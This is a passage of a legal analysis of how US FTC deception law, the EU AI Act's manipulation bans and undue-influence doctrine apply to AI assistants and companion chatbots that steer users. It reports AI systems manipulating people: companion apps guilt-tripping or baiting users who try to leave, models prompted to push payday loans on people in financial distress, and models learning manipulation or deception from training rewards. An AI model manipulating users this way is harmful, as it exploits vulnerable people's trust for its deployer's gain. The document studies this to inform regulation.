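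That answer works for some promises. "Fair and Balanced" describes the content of the news, so the FTC would have to assess that content to show the slogan was false. But "We do not train our assistant to take sides on diet" describes what the developer did, and the FTC could use training records to disprove it without deciding whether people should eat meat. A court drew a similar line in *FTC v. Agora Financial*, a case about a book that offered a diabetes treatment plan. It declined to assess the book's medical claims because the defendants were selling a book, not a treatment, but it found two misrepresentations in the advertising.

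*Moody* also leaves questions about AI unsettled. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to a language model. This is awkward for the FTC because its theory requires the company to have steered the model deliberately, and the more clearly a developer chose the view its model promotes, the more the conduct resembles protected editorial judgment.

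### Colorado's AI law

Executive Order 14365 singled out Colorado, whose original AI Act required companies to guard against discriminatory results in areas such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, but the FTC believes the new version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, "poses many of the same concerns". The agency argues that a developer that fears liability may alter its model's outputs without telling users, that this would deceive them, and that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, a state law that requires deception. Sayyed replies that a developer can obey both laws by altering the outputs and telling users, which the FTC accepts as a way to avoid deception. ICLE also thinks that companies can generally comply with both state AI laws and Section 5. Arnold & Porter notes that federal law can also override a state law that obstructs its purpose, even if companies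 could obey both, so the FTC has a second argument. Neither argument has succeeded in court, and a non-binding policy statement cannot override a state law by itself. If Colorado's law compels speech unconstitutionally, Sayyed thinks the proper remedy is a First Amendment challenge, like the one against another Colorado law in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

### The lasagne recipe and the running shoe

The taught view in case 3 fits the theory if users do not expect it, because the developer chose the aim, trained the model to pursue it and did not tell users. The theory applies best when the assistant simply offers lentil lasagne first, without revealing its leaning. Users are less likely to notice or complain about this than about an open argument against beef, which reveals the leaning and which they can ignore.

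Users' expectations would depend on the product. Users of a vegan cooking app wouldn't be surprised if it left out beef, but users of a general assistant might be, though the FTC would need evidence of that. A developer whose aim is to protect users' health can argue that people expect an assistant to have that aim, among others.

The FTC would also find it hard to show that the slant is material. The hidden aim can affect what people buy, as when a user buys lentils instead of beef, but few would pay for a different assistant because of one recipe. The FTC would also be asking a court to penalise a company that doesn't sell food for an opinion about food. The case would be much easier if the developer had advertised its assistant as neutral on such questions.

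In case 4, nobody decided that the model should prefer one brand of running shoe, though the developer may have chosen to reward confident answers. The FTC excludes errors that come from technical limits, and this exclusion probably covers the preference at first.

If a researcher measures the preference and the developer keeps it because correcting it would cost too much, keeping it becomes a deliberate decision. But the FTC takes AI companies to promise the best output within technical and resource limits, and the developer can argue that the cost of a correction is one of those limits. The FTC could answer that a company cannot call every saving a resource limit, especially if the correction would be cheap compared with its revenue.

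The ordinary deception test suits this case better because it does not require intent. If the developer keeps advertising unbiased shopping advice after seeing the measurement, its own records contradict its claim, as Workado's tests contradicted the accuracy it advertised. The developer also could not defend itself by saying that no employee picked the shoe. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection liability extends to the actions of autonomous agents, and a recommendation is a much simpler case than an agent acting alone.

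A rule that depends on deliberate steering may discourage developers from looking for accidental preferences, since a company cannot deliberately keep a preference it does not know about. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether they properly document their decisions about steering and optimisation. Such records could help the developer in case 4 show that the preference began as an accident, but they would also show when the developer found out about it.

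### Paid steering as an easier target

The FTC's reasoning applies more easily to paid steering than to ideological steering, though most of its examples are about ideology. The proposal includes profit as a possible motive, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Szóka and colleagues, who consider most of the proposal unconstitutional, accept that an assistant may deceive users if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest.

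One reason is constitutional. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated pamphlets as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. No single feature would have been enough. The paid hotel recommendation in case 1 has all three. The argument against beef has none if the developer does not sell food. The running shoe case is in between, because the model names a product but its developer gains nothing from the sale.

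Evidence of paid steering is also easier to obtain. A payment leaves a contract and an invoice, whereas an ideological aim may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary judgment about what makes a good answer.

The new theory adds little in case 1, where the older rules on disguised advertising already apply. It could matter more in case 2, where the developer recommends its own subscription. The developer can argue under the older rules that everyone expects a company to promote its own products. The new theory could let the FTC argue that the company had promised to look for the best way to track receipts and had secretly trained the model to increase sales. Sayyed's objections would still apply, and the FTC would have to find that promise in the developer's own marketing. A free spreadsheet that does the job would at least give the FTC a concrete alternative to compare with the subscription.

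The theory is less useful against the companion in case 5, which openly asks the user to buy a premium plan. It would become relevant if the deployer had trained the companion to deepen users' attachment so that they would pay more, while advertising it as designed only for their wellbeing.

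## Manipulation under Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Rules against concealment do little to protect the lonely user of the AI companion in case 5. Article 5 of the EU AI Act could do more, because it bans some manipulative AI systems even when people can see the attempt to influence them. Two of its bans concern manipulation, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone against certain harmful techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

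The Act does not define most of the key terms. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain them most fully. These guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Their examples are only indicative, so an authority still has to assess each system on its own facts.

### The conditions of the main ban

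Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions are met:

1. A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or have that objective. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
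4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

The first condition is easy to meet because it covers free and paid services, and applies to both the company that supplies a system and the company that uses it. The travel site in case 1 probably counts as both, since it built the booking assistant, markets it under its own name and runs it. The Commission expects the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable harmful manipulation and to forbid such uses in its terms. A deployer remains responsible for what it does with the system, whatever those terms say. Research before release is exempt, so a developer can study how manipulative its model might become.

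### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example through an image shown too briefly to notice or a voice hidden under music. Users read a chatbot's answer consciously, so ordinary text will rarely qualify. However, the Commission also lists misdirection as a subliminal technique, which draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. An assistant that praises a sponsored hotel at length and gives each rival one flat sentence does something similar, but calling this subliminal would require a very broad reading of the term.

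A purposefully manipulative technique aims to influence a person's behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. It typically exploits cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or the person's circumstances. The Commission's examples include background sounds that make users anxious and persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. A technique can qualify even if the person notices it, as long as they cannot control or resist its effect. This matters for the companion, whose user can see the sales pitch but may find it hard to refuse.

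Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission's main example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to commit fraud. The paid hotel recommendation is much milder, but it also misleads the traveller about why the hotel is on the list.

### Manipulation that no human intended

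The Commission says that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate. A model may learn manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If manipulating the raters earns better ratings, training can strengthen the manipulation. A model can similarly learn to deceive if deception improves its performance on a task.

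For the third condition, the Commission likewise accepts that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives. A system that distorts behaviour without any such objective also meets the condition.

Advocacy that a model learned in training could therefore fall under the ban even if no record shows that anyone intended it. The FTC's proposed theory about hidden aims, by contrast, requires a company to have steered its model deliberately. A European authority could start by testing how the model affects people's decisions, without having to identify who chose the training examples.

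However, the Commission does not count manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the provider took appropriate precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. In the Commission's view, a chatbot that sometimes makes things up may also fall outside the ban if its provider has told users about this limitation, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

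The guidelines do not define "incidental". An occasional pushy sentence presumably qualifies, but repeated pressure from a model whose training rewarded sales probably does not, even if nobody at the company noticed it. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that should promote healthy habits but encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if a heart attack or another serious health problem is a foreseeable result and the provider did not take suitable precautions.

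A court might not go this far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees with the Commission that the ban does not require an intention to manipulate. The third condition supports this, since the Act mentions an "effect" as an alternative to an objective. The argument is weaker for the second condition, where "purposefully" must be given some meaning. Grammatically, the word may also apply to "deceptive", although the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category. A developer facing a large fine over a side effect of training would surely raise both points.

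### Where persuasion ends

The third condition is that the technique must substantially reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says that people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour to make such a decision. A traveller who does not know that an assistant favours one hotel chain lacks part of that knowledge.

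An authority can act before people have made bad decisions, but it needs enough evidence that the system can distort their decisions, such as scientific findings or data on user behaviour. It should usually consider the effect on the average member of the affected group, much as consumer law does. If the manipulation is highly personalised, it can instead consider the effect on a particular individual. Experiments like the one on book buyers could help with these assessments.

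Persuasion remains lawful. The Commission describes it as transparent, giving relevant and accurate information, and leaving people able to evaluate what they hear. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation, by contrast, is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. Consent can also make a difference. For example, a language course could use subliminal techniques if it explained them and its students freely agreed.

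The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator and harms the other person, whereas persuasion aligns their interests. This is a poor test for commerce, because every seller hopes to gain from a sale, and a buyer can be happy with a product that a manipulative assistant sold them. A better test seems to be whether the assistant is open about what it is doing, though this does not settle the case of the companion.

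Advertising is not inherently manipulative, even when AI tailors it to a user's preferences. The Commission's example of manipulation is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. An assistant that has chatted with someone for months might be able to identify those moments from their messages alone. If it waits until a user sounds miserable and then recommends an expensive purchase, it is closer to the Commission's example than to an ordinary personalised advertisement.

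A company can also cite its compliance with other laws, such as data protection and consumer law, as a sign that it is persuading lawfully. This would not help the travel site in case 1, because an unlabelled paid recommendation probably breaches consumer law already.

### How much harm is significant

The prohibition does not cover most commercial advocacy because it requires significant harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission would consider how severe the harm is, its context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. It also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

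Suppose the hidden payment in case 1 leads a guest to a hotel that costs €30 a night more than an equally good one. Over three nights the guest loses €90, which is hardly significant for most people who can afford a holiday. If the same thing happens to a million guests, they lose €90 million in total. Whether that total can meet the condition is one of the most important open questions about the ban.

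There are good arguments that it can. The Act refers to significant harm to a "group of persons" as well as to individuals. The Commission counts the number of people affected as a factor and wants authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects. But it also writes that the individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case". The passages are compatible if large numbers can be decisive when each person's harm is already serious, but cannot make up for losses that are trivial to each person. On that reading, the million guests do not meet the condition. A court could give more weight to the Act's reference to groups, though a narrow reading of the ban would weigh against that.

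Repeated losses to one person can be counted together, because the Commission expressly includes the cumulative effects of several actions. It also accepts that short-lived effects may matter if they occur often. If an assistant costs a user an extra €90 every month, the user loses €1,080 a year, which could be significant for someone on a low income. An assistant that handles a household's everyday shopping is therefore more likely to cross the threshold than a travel site that people use once a year.

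Consumer law does not require significant harm, as the Commission acknowledges. A likely effect on the consumer's transactional decision is enough. The paid hotel can therefore be unlawful under consumer law but fall well outside Article 5. The manipulation ban in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would not depend on significant harm either. In other respects, Article 5 is broader than consumer law. It protects people outside commercial settings, covers harm to their health as well as their money, and does not require a link to the sale of a product.

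### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability a person has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort the person's behaviour, or have that objective, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not have to use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. An authority also does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, since the ban rests on the assumption that people in these groups may be less able to protect themselves. A harm that is minor for most adults may be significant for a child.

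Several of the Commission's examples involve sales. One is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Another is a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance. A third is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are desperate for money.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, a prompt led most models to promote payday loans to a user in financial distress, which is close to that last example. The Commission says that over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation, and an expensive loan can do serious damage to someone already in debt. The tests involved no real borrowers, so they do not show harm. But a deployer that wrote such a prompt for a real service would run a much greater risk under Article 5 than one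 that sold places in a list of hotels.

The Commission considers that loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation" under the Act, because anyone may experience it and it is not specific to a social or economic group. It takes "specific" to mean a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. This interpretation is open to challenge, since a person who has lived for years without friends or visitors is in a social situation in the ordinary sense. However, the examples in the Act's recitals, which include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, fit the Commission's reading better.

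Many lonely people are protected for another reason, such as their age. The Commission notes that many older people are isolated and that a system may exploit this. It also warns that children easily become attached to AI systems that imitate human emotions. An AI companion that sells a subscription to a lonely 85-year-old by exploiting their reduced capacity could fall under Article 5(1)(b). The same pitch to a lonely 40-year-old would be prohibited only if it met the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

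### The hotel, the recipe, the shoe and the companion

All four cases meet the first condition, assuming the companies offer their systems in the EU. The table shows whether each case is likely to meet the remaining conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

| Case | Technique | Material distortion | Significant harm | Ban applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid hotel | Probably deceptive | Possible, mainly with active persuasion | No, at ordinary prices | Probably not |
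| 3. Taught view | Doubtful | Unlikely | No | No |
| 4. Running shoe | Probably incidental | Possible | No | No |
| 5. Companion | Probably manipulative | Likely | Depends on the user | Possibly |

In case 1, a high place in the list may not distort many decisions, since only active persuasion had a clear effect in the book experiments. Even if the assistant argued hard for the hotel, a guest who got a good room at a fair price would not have suffered significant harm. An overpriced flight, like those in the tests by Wu and colleagues, could be serious for a poor traveller, but it is uncertain whether one such purchase would count as significant harm.

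Case 3, in which the assistant adds an argument against beef to a lasagne recipe, shows how Article 5 differs from consumer law. Article 5 can apply even though the developer sells no food, and the Commission's account of distorted behaviour includes the formation of opinions and beliefs. But an argument that users can read and reject is ordinary persuasion. Offering lentil lasagne first without explaining why is less open, but it hardly deprives anyone of a free choice. Eating lentils is also not a significant harm. The ban could apply if the developer had taught the model a dangerous view, for example that people with diabetes should stop taking insulin.

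The running shoe in case 4 also does not meet the harm requirement, since the rival brands are equally good, and naming one brand too often is not obviously a manipulative technique. Once the researcher reports the preference and the developer keeps it, the developer can no longer say that it was unaware. The Commission takes a similar view of discrimination under Article 5(1)(b). A provider does not automatically exploit poor people if its system disadvantages them by accident, but it may do so if it knows that the system discriminates unlawfully, is aware that significant harm is likely and fails to correct it. The developer's knowledge alone would not bring the shoe case under the ban, but knowledge could matter a great deal if the model favoured a food supplement that interacts badly with a common medicine.

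The companion in case 5 is the most likely to meet every condition, because it uses the user's attachment to make a sale. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to exploit emotional dependency in advertisements and push people into seriously harmful financial decisions. It also describes a companionship app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to harms including suicide. But it says the ban does not cover a companion whose human-like design increases engagement and is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm.

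The outcome therefore depends on what the premium plan does to this user. Several hundred dollars a year may leave some people with unpaid bills, though others can afford it. Psychological harm could also count if the plan deepens the attachment and the user withdraws from other people. The deployer might reply that the user was already depressed, and the Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a company could not reasonably foresee. But this defence would be weaker for a company that sells companionship than for one that offers a general assistant, because the companionship company can foresee that some customers will be lonely.

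### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €140 million. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €700,000.

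Each member state's market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with EU rules, can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, so a researcher or consumer group could report the companion even if its user never did.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, moved part of this work to the Commission's AI Office. The Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or another company in its group. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including some for financial institutions. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy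 Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

The AI Office would normally supervise ChatGPT and Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic each develop both the model and the assistant. A travel site or companion start-up that builds its assistant on another company's model would remain under a national authority.

The AI Office can enter business premises, examine data, question staff, and order a company to give access to its system and explain it. It can also make a company's promises to change its conduct binding, and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. These powers would help most with trained-in advocacy, where the evidence is in training records and internal tests that users cannot see. If a national authority asks the AI Office to examine a system, the office must say within four months whether it will act.

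No decision against a company under either manipulation ban appears to have been made public by early December 2026, which may partly be because enforcement started slowly. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliament and Council still cited delays in setting them up when they amended the Act in July 2026.

### Complaints about scope and vagueness

The current ban is wider than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm, not financial loss. The final version is still narrow where it concerns shopping. It does not cover hidden practices that take a little from each of a very large number of people, although a profitable advertising business would probably work this way. It also gives lonely adults no special protection from products that profit from loneliness.

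Others object that the ban is unclear. heise online's *AI Act in practice* reports that the undefined terms in Article 5 are so open to interpretation that companies and public bodies have difficulty knowing what is allowed. The guidelines help, but many of their examples are systems that cause serious harm and so may be banned. They are less useful for borderline products such as the companion, where the company most needs an answer.

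The Commission argues for a narrow reading of Article 5 because the prohibited practices interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The article's vagueness is another reason to read it narrowly, since a company should be able to know in advance what could cost it 7% of its turnover. Consumer law already covers misleading sales, so a narrow Article 5 does not make the paid hotel recommendation lawful. But consumer law may not apply to a harmful view that promotes no product, so this last argument does not extend to that case.

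The 2026 amendment suggests one way to make the ban clearer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the amendment left the wording of both manipulation bans unchanged. But it added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans do not require proof of significant harm. They also state in the law itself that a provider is responsible for output it did not intend when the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

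A comparable rule for unintended manipulation exists only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Writing it into Article 5(1)(a) would give developers a clearer duty to test their models for manipulative behaviour and correct it. Removing the harm threshold as well would be riskier. An inspector can usually recognise a forged sexual image on sight, but has to judge whether a sales pitch took away someone's free choice. Without the threshold, that judgment could expose much ordinary advertising to the Act's highest fines.

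## Undue influence: when persuasion abuses trust or pressure

The lonely user in case 5, who buys a premium plan from a companion chatbot, may just want the money back. In American and English law, a court can set aside a contract if one side won the other's consent through undue influence, by abusing a relationship of trust or applying excessive pressure. The buyer need not prove a false statement or the significant harm that Article 5 of the AI Act requires. The usual remedy is rescission, in which each side returns what it received. EU consumer law also uses the term "undue influence" for a sales practice that authorities can stop.

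### Unfair persuasion in American law

Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or who can justifiably assume from their relationship that the persuader will not act against their welfare. The Restatement is a summary of American contract law that does not bind courts, but they often adopt its rules. Whether persuasion was unfair depends on the facts. The textbook chapter *Real Assent* includes among these how unfair the resulting bargain is and whether independent advice was available.

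A California appeals court described the signs of excessive pressure in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. According to his complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. He alleged that they claimed to have his interests at heart and said the district would fire him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once. He signed, and the charges were dismissed a month later.

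The court found that these allegations described undue influence, or persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", but not fraud, an unlawful threat or a confidential relationship. Undue influence involves a susceptible person and excessive pressure, and more of one can make up for less of the other. The susceptibility can be temporary and can come from emotional anguish. The court allowed Odorizzi to pursue his claim without deciding whether the visit happened as he described.

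It also listed seven signs of over-persuasion, several of which usually occur together:

| Sign | Odorizzi's allegations | Companion in case 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | Just after arrest and release on bail | Their usual evening chat |
| Unusual place | His apartment | The app, as always |
| Demand to finish at once | Yes | No |
| Extreme emphasis on the cost of delay | Dismissal and publicity | No |
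| Several persuaders | Two | One |
| No adviser present | Yes | Yes |
| Claim that there is no time for advice | Yes | No |

The companion shows only one clear sign of undue influence. The court thought that Odorizzi could hardly have complained if the superintendent had explained his options during office hours and given him the night to decide. The user in case 5 similarly has a whole day between the two requests.

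Pressure applied slowly can still count as undue influence. The court cited earlier cases about persistent nagging of an elderly spouse and constant pleading with a senile husband. An AI companion that brought up the premium plan every evening for two months, despite repeated refusals, would be much closer to those cases than one that asked twice.

### Trust and unexplained transactions in English law

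The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (No 2)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals. Most concerned wives who had pledged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, described two kinds of undue influence. One is open pressure, such as unlawful threats. The other is the abuse of a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another, and it can occur without open persuasion.

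The person who alleges undue influence must prove it, but two facts together normally shift the burden of producing evidence to the other side:

1. The claimant trusted the other party with their financial affairs, or the other party had gained ascendancy over them.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the parties' relationship does not readily account for it.

The court can then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. For a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence, and the claimant only has to show that the transaction calls for explanation. Marriage is not one of these relationships, and a court is unlikely to add the relationship between a user and a companion chatbot.

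The second condition keeps ordinary gifts, such as birthday presents, from being treated as suspicious. Lord Nicholls took it from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave away almost all her property. A gift needs explanation only if it is too large to be accounted for by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. By that standard, spending a few hundred dollars a year on a product that someone enjoys every evening is easy to explain. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend, and spending on that scale would be harder to explain.

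If the burden does not shift, the user can still try to prove the abuse directly. Users have an advantage over the wives in *Etridge* because the deployer probably has a record of everything its companion chatbot wrote. Lord Nicholls observed that nobody can investigate what passes between husband and wife in their own home.

### Aggressive practices in the UCPD

Under the UCPD, undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. It is one of three ways a practice can be aggressive, along with harassment and coercion. Under Article 8, the practice must also significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, or be likely to, and so affect a transactional decision. Article 9 lists what authorities should consider, including the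 timing and persistence of the practice and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

The deployer in case 5 has power that an ordinary shop lacks, because it controls the companion's personality and memory and can shut it down. Figueroa cites reports that a group of women in China suffered psychological distress when a popular "boyfriend app" closed. A deployer would clearly exploit this power if its companion hinted that it would forget the user unless they upgraded. A promise of greater closeness is milder pressure, but it also offers something only the deployer can grant.

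Pressure is harder to show. In *Orange Polska* (C-628/17, 2019), a telecoms company's customers had to decide whether to sign a contract while the courier who had brought it waited. The Court of Justice held that this was not aggressive in itself. According to a summary by the law firm Vogel & Vogel (2019), it could become so if the courier made the customer uncomfortable or confused their thinking, for example by warning that a delay would mean worse terms. Another of the Court's examples is a courier who says his employer may rate him poorly if the customer does not sign.

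If a waiting courier does not amount to pressure, a companion's constant availability probably doesn't either, particularly when the user can close the app. But what the companion says can amount to pressure. If it claims that a refusal will hurt it, it makes the same kind of appeal as the courier worried about his appraisal.

Entry 30 of the UCPD's blacklist bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they do not buy. A chatbot's plea to subscribe so that the company does not switch it off is similar, although a chatbot has no livelihood. Entry 26 bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media. It could cover repeated notifications about the premium plan, though it is less clear that it covers a remark in a chat that the user opened.

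The informed-decision element is also uncertain because the user knows the price and roughly who receives the money. An authority would have to argue that attachment prevents the user from weighing those facts. If the deployer aims its product specifically at lonely people, the authority can assess the effect on the average lonely person. This helps the authority because the Commission does not count loneliness as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

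The EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would regulate emotional attachment to AI directly. Providers of AI companions that minors can access would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and the duty would extend to general chatbots. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The proposal is meant to protect minors, so it would probably do little for an adult in case 5.

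### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Some companion apps already use emotional appeals to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short chats per app and ended each with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or implying that they needed permission to leave. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companion apps do not have to behave this way. The audit cannot show whether the other companies chose these tactics or their models picked them up in training.

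The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In the first experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. The table shows what participants did, on average, after three of those replies.

| Companion's reply | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea not to leave, because it existed only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
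| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages that followed each of the manipulative replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In the 250 continued chats that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

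These results support the claim that emotional wording can change behaviour without giving people anything they enjoy. They are weaker evidence of undue influence, because the experiments measured messages and time, not purchases, and staying another minute and a half is a small loss. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, which suggests it does not depend on trust. The months-long attachment in case 5 might make guilt more effective, but the study did not test this, and *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* notes a lack of research on long-term effects.

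The hint, the most effective tactic, also looks least like pressure. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated it. They found the hint more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them significantly more eager to leave the app or more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Replies that pleaded with users or pretended to restrain them did both. A court that looks for coercion would therefore tend to catch companions that use less effective tactics and miss those that are best at keeping users in the app.

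### Trust in a program

People can become attached to a program even when they know it is a program. Figueroa recalls that the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the 1966 chatbot ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But under the Restatement, the user must also be justified in assuming that the other party will not act against the user's welfare. The deployer can argue that users are not justified in assuming this about a subscription product that tries to sell them a more expensive subscription.

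A deployer's argument that a consumer was foolish to trust its AI is weaker if the deployer invited that trust. Replika, for example, markets itself as "The AI companion who cares". Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI systems sold as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate the trust and vulnerability on which fiduciary law, which requires some people to act in another's interest, has always depended. A company that profits from such trust should not be able to use this defence.

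In English law, the trust that helps shift the burden of proof normally concerns money, and the user tells the companion secrets but does not ask it to manage their savings. However, Lord Nicholls declined to limit the doctrine to a closed list of relationships, and he included cases of dependence and the exploitation of vulnerable people. In *Odorizzi*, the court required no relationship of trust. The user's claim is therefore weakened mainly by the mild pressure and the ordinary purchase, and less by the fact that the companion is software.

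### Whose influence it is

The companion cannot be a party to the contract, so the user must attribute its influence to the deployer. This should be fairly easy when the deployer sells its own plan through its own chatbot. The superintendent and principal in *Odorizzi* acted for the school district, and the UCPD likewise covers anyone acting for a trader. In *Russo v. Miller*, a Maine case summarized by LexPlug, people secretly working for the buyers persuaded a woman with a history of psychiatric illness to sell her property far too cheaply, and the court held that she could cancel the sale. It would be odd if the result were different because the buyers had used a chatbot instead.

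Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, observe that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI systems are not sentient and pursue purposes that humans define. This could support either side. The deployer might object that nobody told the companion to press lonely users, and a program cannot intend to abuse anyone's trust. But the company that gave it a sales target can have that intent, and it keeps the money. If the pressure came from training and the company did not know about it, a court would have to decide whether the effect on the user is enough to establish undue influence.

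An undue influence claim is harder if the AI companion sells another company's product. In English law, the contract traditionally stands unless the seller knew of the influence. Section 177 of the US Restatement (Second) of Contracts protects a seller who gave value in good faith without reason to know of it. English courts are stricter with banks that lend against a family home, and *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) adds a 2025 UK Supreme Court decision on such lending to the leading cases. Even under the ordinary rules, an advertiser that paid for emotional appeals would know about them.

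### A single hotel recommendation

The hidden payment for the hotel recommendation in case 1 is a problem of deception, but the recommendation would almost certainly not count as undue influence. The traveller asks one question, gets a list and can book whenever they like. The *Odorizzi* court warned that the doctrine does not rescue people from ordinary bad bargains, such as a dress bought on impulse from a saleswoman who "used all her wiles". A hotel room at a normal price also calls for no explanation, and the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices apply only where there is pressure.

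The result could change for an assistant that has managed someone's money and bookings for years. In Lord Nicholls's typical example, one person trusts another to look after their affairs, and the other puts their own interests first. The assistant fits that description better than the companion does, even if it never says anything emotional. The user would still need to show a transaction that calls for explanation, such as moving most of their savings into a product that pays the deployer a commission.

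### Proposals and limits

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied undue influence to an AI system. The best-known lawsuits over AI companions concern deaths. Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, describes wrongful-death claims pending in several states after the suicides of teenage users. The parties in one of the first cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits.

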